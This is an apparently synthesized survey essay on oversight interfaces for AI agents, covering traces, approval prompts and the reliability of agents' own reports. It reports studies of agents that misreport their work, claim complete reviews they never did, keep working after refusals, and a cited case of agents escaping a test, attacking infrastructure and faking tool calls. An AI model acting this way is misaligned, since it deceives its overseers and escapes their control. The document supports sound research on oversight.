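# How the design of oversight interfaces affects who can supervise AI systems

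## What an overseer of AI does and what the interface must supply

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening, that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. An overseer is a person who monitors the system and can change or stop what it does. The overseer works through an oversight interface, which consists of the displays, prompts, alerts and controls that connect the person to the system. Researchers have studied such interfaces for decades in power stations, aircraft and factories. These interfaces now matter to many more people because companies sell AI agents, and anyone who gives an agent a task becomes its overseer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

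A person who wants a hotel room can give the job to Gemini, Google's AI model, in the Chrome browser. The person types the request, reads the plan that appears and clicks Start Task, according to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. An icon marks the tab in which the agent is working. The technology news site 9to5Google (2026) also describes a glow around the tab and a side panel that lists each step. The person can press Stop, or press Take over task, do a step by hand and then press Give back task. Before the agent sends a message or submits a form, Chrome may show an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse that action. The person usually handles payment. A picture in Google's product announcement, *The new era of browsing*, shows an Expedia booking beside a request to take over.

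The overseer has a plan to read, a list of steps, notifications and a few buttons. Google warns on its help page that the AI may click the wrong link, put the wrong quantity in the cart, buy something without permission, or report that a task is finished when it isn't. The page also makes the user responsible for all of this, including unexpected purchases. Whether a glowing tab and a few buttons equip a person for that responsibility is an old question about interface design.

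### Supervisory control, from remote arms to AI agents

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, instead of doing the task by hand. Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who did much to establish the field, traces it to mechanical arms that let people handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Engineers later put such arms on submarines and spacecraft. Signals take time to travel to the moon and back, so an operator who steers an arm there continuously is reacting to where it used to be. One remedy is to move the arm a little, wait, and move it again. In the 1960s Sheridan and a colleague, Ferrell, worked on another, in which the operator sends the remote machine a goal and a computer at the far end manages the fine movements using its own sensors. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*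 (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the same arrangement for underwater search and recovery.

The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a human supervisor gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives a lift operator as the simplest case. The doors close automatically, but an operator who sees a passenger coming can press "door open". This is an override, which replaces or reverses the system's decision without necessarily stopping the system. The report divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. The person booking a hotel goes through all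 five, though perhaps without noticing that they are learning.

Sheridan and Hennessy also described what a well-designed system would give its supervisor. It would provide only the information appropriate to the decision, in the most understandable form. It would draw attention to conditions that may need it, and suggest courses of action or show where each is likely to lead. This remains a reasonable specification for a screen that shows an agent's work. Providing only the appropriate information is the hard part, because nobody knows beforehand which of an agent's many steps will matter.

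The supervisors Sheridan and Hennessy had in mind in 1984 were mostly trained operators of a plant or a vehicle, with supervision as their job. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user of an AI agent must oversee it while pursuing their own goal. Agents also produce plans, actions and text faster than a person can properly review them, and much of that output has no single correct answer to check against.

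### Gates, switches and timing

People often use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely to describe an overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them more sharply by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process yields no output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs by default and they can prevent, modify or override the result. In the hotel example, the payment step puts the person in the loop, and the Stop button puts them on the loop. Inattention in the loop only delays the process, unless the person clicks without reading, whereas inattention on the loop lets the error through.

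Baum and Laux conclude that only the switch counts as oversight proper. In their view, someone who must click "approve" on every output, and does so routinely, is a component of the process and supplies no oversight. They are right about routine approval, but their strict usage fits current agents poorly. An approval prompt may be the only moment when the user looks at what the agent is doing, and a person who reads it and refuses has exercised oversight. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles. They treat this as a design problem, since a person who helps run a process has less critical distance from it, and they suggest adding an independent reviewer or showing the person where their judgment departs from an outside benchmark.

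What an overseer can change also depends on timing. Oversight in real time can change an output before it takes effect, while oversight afterwards, through logs or audits, can change only how the system behaves next time. Oversight in advance sets limits on what the system may do. Oversight counts as real-time if it happens before the output takes effect, however long the review takes. If an office holds a day's decisions until somebody has reviewed the batch, Baum and Laux call that real-time oversight with a delay. They use a self-driving car to show how one person can do several kinds of oversight at once. The driver can override the route while the car is moving. Emergency braking happens too fast to override, but a person can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

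Software developers who work with agents already spread their effort this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study, describes developers revising plans with the agent before it starts, steering it as it works and reviewing the result. Review is the most visible of these activities. In larger organisations the work may fall to different people. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer who watches for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer who can order retraining. Because their tasks differ, these three people need quite different screens.

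### Four conditions, and what an interface can do about each

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own attention and actions, and have motives that fit the role. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

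Of the conditions for oversight, power seems to depend most on the interface's controls. A factory robot needs a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, the ability to disregard the ranking may be enough. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An interface can supply the button, but what the button does depends on the system behind it. For example, Gemini Spark is a Google agent that can use Chrome for its browsing. According to Google, pressing Stop in the Chrome side panel ends the browsing, but Gemini may try to continue the task with a remote browser or a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user must press a separate Stop button in Spark's own text box. Both buttons work, but a user who presses only the first may wrongly believe they have cancelled the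 task.

Displays can help most with knowledge. The overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would cause. An interface can offer explanations and logs, or select the outputs that most need review. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page for a similar agent, lists what users should check before they confirm an action, including the website and recipient, the item and date, any change in price, and the action itself. A good confirmation prompt can show all of these together, but it can't supply the background needed to judge them, such as whether the price is fair or whether the hotel is on the wrong side of the city. Displays also malfunction. OpenAI's known issues include a task that appears paused on an iPhone after the user has approved an action, and a final screenshot that is blank although the task is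 complete.

Power and knowledge seem to affect each other, at least in how people experience them. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone study in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less causally connected to the crash and less knowledgeable. These feelings don't measure what the participants knew, but a person who thinks the controls are useless has little reason to study the display.

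Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Their example is a person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An interface can slow the system's output or reduce what the person has to watch, but it cannot change how well they slept or when the work is due. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, admitted to approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

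Of the conditions for oversight, motives are the one that design influences least. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to guard against unfair AI rankings but also wants only the candidates who look best on paper, a conflict that no interface removes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work may encourage the right intentions, though designers may be unable to stop people who have bad ones. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) offers some evidence. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. The researchers made six changes to the interface, including a filter for choosing conversations, which made the job more stimulating, and a way to share cases with other tutors, which created a sense of community.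 The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, with some reason, since the course used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Eight people on one course is a small sample, but they were doing their ordinary job over a full term, which is rare in this research.

### What attention and memory allow

Several findings from psychology explain why a person with every control and every fact on screen may still miss an error.

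Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention. Someone who approves a coding agent's next command has to keep in mind the agent's plan, what it has already changed and the current state of the files while judging the command itself. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces do little to support this.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies these levels to people who supervise automated vehicles remotely. A traveller might see that the agent has moved a flight by a day, understand that the new ticket is non-refundable, and foresee that the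 agent is about to reserve the hotel for the wrong night. A list of steps helps the traveller with the first level but mostly leaves them to work out the other two.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came from the experimenters rather than a working product, so the size of the drop may not carry over to hospitals. Still,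 the result seems a clear reason for caution about showing people the machine's answer before they have formed their own.

Vigilance, or alert watchfulness, declines with time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. They missed more of these as the session went on, with a clear decline in performance after the first half hour. Mackworth found that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become worse at telling targets from non-targets, demand more evidence before reporting a target, or simply stop looking. The cause matters for interface design because a more distinct signal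 might help watchers who have trouble recognizing targets but would not help those who have stopped looking.

Bainbridge (1983) showed in *Ironies of Automation* how such limits combine. Designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when the system fails. By then the operator's skills have faded from disuse (a concern researchers now raise about users of AI), and the operator lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over in an emergency has no such time. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator.

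Only some of this applies to AI agents. Bainbridge saw that sudden takeovers, in which a person has to perform the machine's task, cause the most trouble when nobody can safely halt the process, as with an aircraft in flight. A half-finished hotel booking, however, can usually wait while the user works out what happened. The difficulty of judging work that one no longer does oneself applies fully to agents.

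### Permission, operation and detection

Sterz and colleagues assume that an overseer knows what a stop button is and can use an ordinary computer. That is reasonable for a general theory, but it leaves out much that matters for interface design. The power to change an outcome requires both permission to intervene and the ability to operate the control, and the overseer must also notice the problem in the first place. An office worker may notice that a shared agent is emailing the wrong clients but have no authority to stop it. A traveller with a hand tremor may have the right to stop a booking but fail to reach the button before the form is sent. Another traveller may have both the authority and a steady hand but never notice that the agent chose the wrong airport. These problems need different solutions, since giving the office worker a Stop button would not help either traveller.

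Differences in sight, movement, knowledge, language and working style affect different parts of oversight. A blind user misses the information in a glow around a tab unless it also reaches a screen reader, software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. Limited movement mainly affects how a person operates controls. Knowledge of the subject affects detection, and so does language, since a person may have to judge an agent's reasoning in a language they read slowly. Working style affects how closely people watch. Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* stay involved while the agent works, and about a quarter reported watching which files it reads. Others step back as their confidence grows. One of them objected that following an agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI", and a person who feels that way is unlikely to be looking at the side panel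 when the agent enters the wrong date in the form.

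## How displays of an agent's work affect error detection

An overseer who looks at the side panel sees some version of a trace, the record an agent shows of its plan, reasoning, actions and screenshots. A full trace is long and mixes the few steps that matter with many page loads, clicks and remarks about what the agent will try next. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* skip the displayed reasoning or stop reading it because there is too much. Designers can shorten a trace by grouping or summarising the steps, but an error is often within a single step, and a summary such as "compared ticket prices" doesn't show whether the agent found every price or guessed one.

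*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. One side of its screen lists the task, the planned steps, each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other side shows the live browser and a series of screenshots. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

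### What people missed in the standard trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene at any time. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or break down, the final result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza task, five of ten for the recipe task and ten of twelve for the aquarium task.

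The pizza error shows how a trace can mislead someone who reads it. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order and believed the log, which showed three items in the cart, when the cart in the browser held two.

The aquarium errors were harder to notice. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average price, the maximum price, or only weekend prices. A display cannot mark any of these choices as an error until the user has said which one they want.

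Many participants looked at the final result first and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss errors when the result, such as a sum of money, looks plausible. Participants also did not always check after noticing a problem. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

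### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to summarize a finished task. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The Citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. It omitted the sequence of actions. The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand and kept the full trace available beside them.

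Participants judged whether each answer was correct. They could also say there was too little information to tell, which counted as a right judgement on some tasks.

| Display | Wrong answers judged rightly | Correct answers judged rightly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
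| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The ranking is suggestive at best, because each display was tested on its own three tasks and the Specification's errors may have been easier to find. People also spent longer with the Specification and opened the full trace more often (eight times, against four for the Flowchart and two for Citation), so some of its advantage may come from that extra checking.

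When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows the order of the steps but not how well the agent carried them out. However, when the Specification left out the process, some participants could not tell how its items fitted together. Preferences varied so much that each of the three summaries, and the full trace, was at least one participant's favourite and another's last choice.

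A diagram can help people find an error when the error is visible in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates AI-written solutions to school maths problems, most with a planted error. Students who saw the solution as a graph, with quantities joined by the operations that connect them, located the faulty step 85% of the time, compared with 66% for students who read plain text. The graph group also did better at the simpler task of judging whether a solution was correct, by 86% to 74%. That comparison is hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%.

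This result probably differs from the Flowchart result because the evidence of an error is in a different place. A student who sees "12 × 4 = 46" can find the mistake from that line alone. When an agent fails to open a page or guesses a price, there is no wrong sum to spot, so the reader has to notice that something is missing.

### One guess in three displays

The aquarium task involves two adults, a child of five and a child of two, who will visit four times in a year. The calculation is short:

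saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes for the family)

If the agent guesses the day price for the five-year-old and its guess is $5 too high, the saving it calculates will be $20 too high, even though its arithmetic is correct.

The full trace includes a line, somewhere among the actions, in which the agent reports that it could not find the youth price and will estimate it. Catching this guess takes a lot of mental effort for a question about a day out, because the reader must spot that line, remember it until the estimate appears in the calculation, and keep track of who is in the family and which of the other prices came from a real page.

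A flowchart of the same work might have boxes for finding day prices, finding pass prices and calculating the saving. These are the right steps in the right order. The agent made the guess in the first step, and to find it the reader has to open the screenshot and notice that the youth price isn't there. The reader doesn't have to remember as much as with the full trace, but has less reason to suspect a mistake.

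A specification can show the problem by marking the youth price as unconfirmed and listing "the family does not live in Washington" as an assumption. The reader then needs to remember very little, since they know where they live and only have to decide whether an estimated price is good enough. Of the three displays, this one is the most likely to expose the wrong assumption, if the list includes it. An agent that doesn't identify its guess as an assumption will not list it, and a short list may then reassure the reader. Two participants in the third study worried about this when they saw few or no assumptions.

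### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

The interface in the third study combined the Specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

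Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of individual results:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with standard trace) ÷ s

Here s is the standard deviation pooled across the two conditions, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the ratio. For example, participants who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the standard trace. Dividing the 1.18-point difference by s, about 1.34, gives 0.88, and multiplying by J reduces this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

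Participants correctly rejected wrong answers faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271 (g = −0.65). Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, which was the largest effect in the study (g = 0.85).

Participants' accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, but their detection rate, the share of real errors that an overseer catches, did not change. Each condition produced 48 judgements, so the rise amounts to two more correct judgements. The published averages imply that both came from correct answers, which participants wrongly rejected twice with the standard trace and never with the new interface. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in each condition.

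The researchers suggest that a column of green ticks may have contributed to participants' added confidence. One participant complained that a tick looks "100% confident". The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

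A study of twelve people can show that a problem exists and, if they explain themselves, suggest why, but it cannot establish the problem's size. The 95% confidence interval for the time effect runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are consistent with anything from a large time saving to a slight loss. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, or from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. The interval for confidence after a missed error runs from almost nothing (0.01) to 1.88. The time and confidence comparisons also group judgements by outcome, so the groups being compared may differ in their people and tasks.

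The setting also limits the results, because participants could open a browser and redo the task themselves. Many did, which may have narrowed the gap between the two interfaces, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The study gives good reason to measure error detection separately from speed and confidence, but it is weak evidence of how much a particular display would change any of them.

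Faster reading is easier to achieve than better error detection. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about agents' traces, such as how an agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with the new interface, compared with 145 seconds with the comparison interface. Accuracy was also higher, at 93% compared with 80%, although some of that difference is due to one participant who scored 50% on the comparison interface. The questions told participants what to look for and where, which an overseer hunting for an unknown error would not know.

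Colour can supply some of that direction. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram and highlights errors in red. In one example, a user followed the red marks to a shell command that had failed because its input was too long. The user saw that the agent had finished its research but could not turn the results into a web page, and that giving it permission to write files would solve the problem. The highlighting helps with failures that the computer can register, but it would not mark the guessed aquarium price, because guessing it caused no failure.

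### Why overseers need evidence the agent did not write

The agent writes much of what an overseer reads in these displays, including the plan, the commentary and the final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such texts with what agents did, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They could make this comparison because the software that runs an agent, rather than the agent itself, logs each tool call (such as a request to read a file or run a command) as it happens.

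The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 at reconstructing the kinds of action in the log. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Reports left out nearly as much when the developer kept the agent's code as when the developer later changed it, so omissions give the overseer little warning that something went wrong.

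The more troubling result is that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plans rather than the work. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. That is often sensible, because an agent learns about the code as it works, and departures from the plan did not predict whether a developer would later correct the result. To compare the plan, log and report, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the contents of each into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the sequence in the report also appeared, in the same order, in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the log. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the work. Scores were typically negative when agents kept to their plans, and rose as the work departed further from them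 (a correlation of 0.55).

An overseer who compares the report with the plan may therefore see a match in the very cases where the work departed from the plan. The measure is coarse because a typical report contains only four claims, and it doesn't show that agents intend to mislead or that the results they report are false. Some reported results are false, though, as in one session where an agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the test files without running them.

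Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, but they drew no conclusions from the results because the model agreed poorly with a human reader and too often judged the agent's claims to be supported. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used human annotation, which gives a firmer figure, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. Both studies drew on the same collection of sessions, recorded by developers who chose to share their work on public projects, so they are not independent.

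In a separate set of claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Many came with genuine evidence. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong place, so the version the user cared about had not changed. Another reported that a repaired service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old version. Displaying the passing tests or the health check next to these claims would have made them more convincing. To help users notice the errors, the display would also have to show which version the evidence was for.

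In a controlled study, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve AI models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to say how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though one distinctive line was enough to count a file as read. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

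The researchers planted errors in the review tasks. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these errors, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Agents covered more files when they were required to delegate parts of the work to other agents, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims of a complete review, so the rates don't describe agents' work in general. The results do show that an overseer cannot tell from the report alone whether the agent read all the files.

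The log can show whether an agent read every file it claims to have reviewed. A display could count the files whose contents reached the agent and show "41 of 60 files opened" beside the claim of a complete review. Logs also contain less obvious warnings. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of the failed runs examined contained information that contradicted the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An interface that highlighted these contradictions would give the overseer something specific to judge.

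In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a display of this kind, which links each of an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks that support it. Their examples from coding and data analysis show that such links can be drawn, but not whether they help people catch more errors. The Magentic-UI results are a reason to ask whether they do. A link to the edit is enough to support "I edited the file", but a claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", needs a link to a test that could have failed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking outcome claims for which the log contains no such check. The overseer still has to judge the work itself, and people miss errors in finished code too.

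The log is trustworthy only while the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The incident is far removed from an ordinary task such as booking a hotel, but it is a good reason to keep the log on a system the agent cannot write to.

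### Showing the state of the work

Even an accurate log only lists events, so the overseer has to work out the current state of the work. Designers of industrial control rooms faced a similar problem. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) proposed displays that make the limits and relationships of the process visible. In a related paper, they criticise displays that give every sensor its own indicator, because people cannot directly observe the properties that matter for the system's goals. For instance, if a tank has separate gauges for the water entering and leaving, an operator has to subtract one reading from the other to learn whether the tank is filling. If the display joins the two readings with a line that tilts when they differ, the operator can see the imbalance at a glance.

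According to the theory, people control a system by responding automatically to what they see, applying a familiar rule, or reasoning from their knowledge of how the system works. Reasoning is slow and effortful, but only reasoning helps when something unforeseen happens. Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that an interface should support all three and never force people to think harder than the task demands. A raw trace is a poor display by that standard because even a routine check requires the reader to reason from events to the state of the work.

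*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) recommends the ecological approach for generative AI, including a consistent match between the limits of the work and the cues on the screen. For well-defined tasks, this could take several forms. A file review could appear as a grid in which unopened files stay grey. The aquarium answer could appear as its equation, with each price linked to the page it came from and any guessed price in a different colour. A blind overseer would need the same information in a form that a screen reader can convey. The specification display partly does this already, because requirements are a kind of limit. But the ticks in the third study came from the agent's own account, whereas a gauge in a power station gets its reading from a sensor.

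The approach is harder to apply to agents that accept any task. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (2025), which applies it to tools for the programming language R, points out that designers must first analyse the work thoroughly and fix its boundaries. They can do this for a power station, where the pipes and physical laws are known, but a general-purpose agent may book a hotel and then review a company's code, and nobody has drawn a diagram that covers both. An AI model could draft a new display for each task, but the display might omit the same limits that the agent had overlooked.

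Users also change their own requirements. In the first Magentic-UI study, people added dishes after seeing the menu and changed the format of a result they had already received. One asked for all the tuna appetizers, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that five was probably enough. Participants in the third study asked to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. That would suit people who work out what they want as they go, though they would still have to notice which assumption needed changing.

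## Approval prompts and why people stop reading them

An approval prompt usually halts the agent until somebody answers it, whereas an overseer can leave a trace unread. Companies have therefore relied on prompts as a main safeguard for agents that can delete files, send messages or spend money. Prompts work only if the person judges the request, but they can answer with one keystroke without reading it.

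### What one prompt asks of a person

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it can read files and run a fixed set of read-only commands without the user's approval. It needs approval to change a file or run most other shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. It also needs approval when the command-screening software cannot determine what a command would do. Commands longer than 10,000 characters always trigger an approval prompt, though few people would read such a long command to the end.

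Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt. It has the heading "Bash command", a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a notice that the command requires approval. The user can answer "Yes" or "No", or give one of two broader approvals. One is "don't ask again", which here covers any command that matches the pattern `npm test *`. The other does the same and also switches the session to auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks actions in the user's place.

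The prompt looks complete, but the user has to infer most of what they need to judge the request. The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project's files define as its tests, so the user needs to know what that script does and whether the agent has changed it since the last approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises any code inside the file.

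Longer commands show more detail but can be harder to read. In another of their examples, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex requested permission for a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user had to work out from the code that only one word would change. Codex also offered to stop asking permission for `sed -i`, which edits files in place, so a user who had checked one harmless replacement could approve later edits without seeing them.

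In Claude Code, "Yes" allows one action. "No" on its own usually stops the agent's turn, but if the user adds a reason, the agent receives it and keeps working, perhaps with a different approach, which is often what the user wants. However, one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separate ways to refuse one action ("don't read my password file") and to rule out a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

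Choosing "Don't ask again" has the most lasting effect. For a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that also applies to future sessions in the same project, whereas permission to edit files ends with the session. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text, so `git log *` covers only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` covers every command of the version-control program Git, including those that discard unsaved work. Approving a chain of commands can save up to five rules at once.

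Anthropic offers an "always allow" option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. This restriction is sensible, but a person who reads `npm test *` still has to imagine every future command that fits it, and the test script may change after they approve the rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, concludes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts.

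### Approval rates in Claude Code

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention to approval prompts as the prompts repeat. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users reject Claude's plans more often, 39% of the time.

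Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

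These figures are consistent with approval fatigue, but the 97% does not prove it. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user still approves 99% of them, only one percentage point fewer than a user who approves everything without reading. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people send a plan back to change its details, and a plan for an afternoon's work contains more to disagree with than a request to run the tests. To distinguish inattention from justified approval, researchers need to include a request whose right answer they already know.

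### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

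The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The company also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

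| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the check to allow a command before it could run would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. This kind of human review therefore adds very little to the check, though people reviewing commands without the check would stop far more if it were added.

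People caught about 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If people's errors were unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Perhaps the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to recognise. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and a few difficult ones could explain the shortfall. A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first misses, which these testers rarely did.

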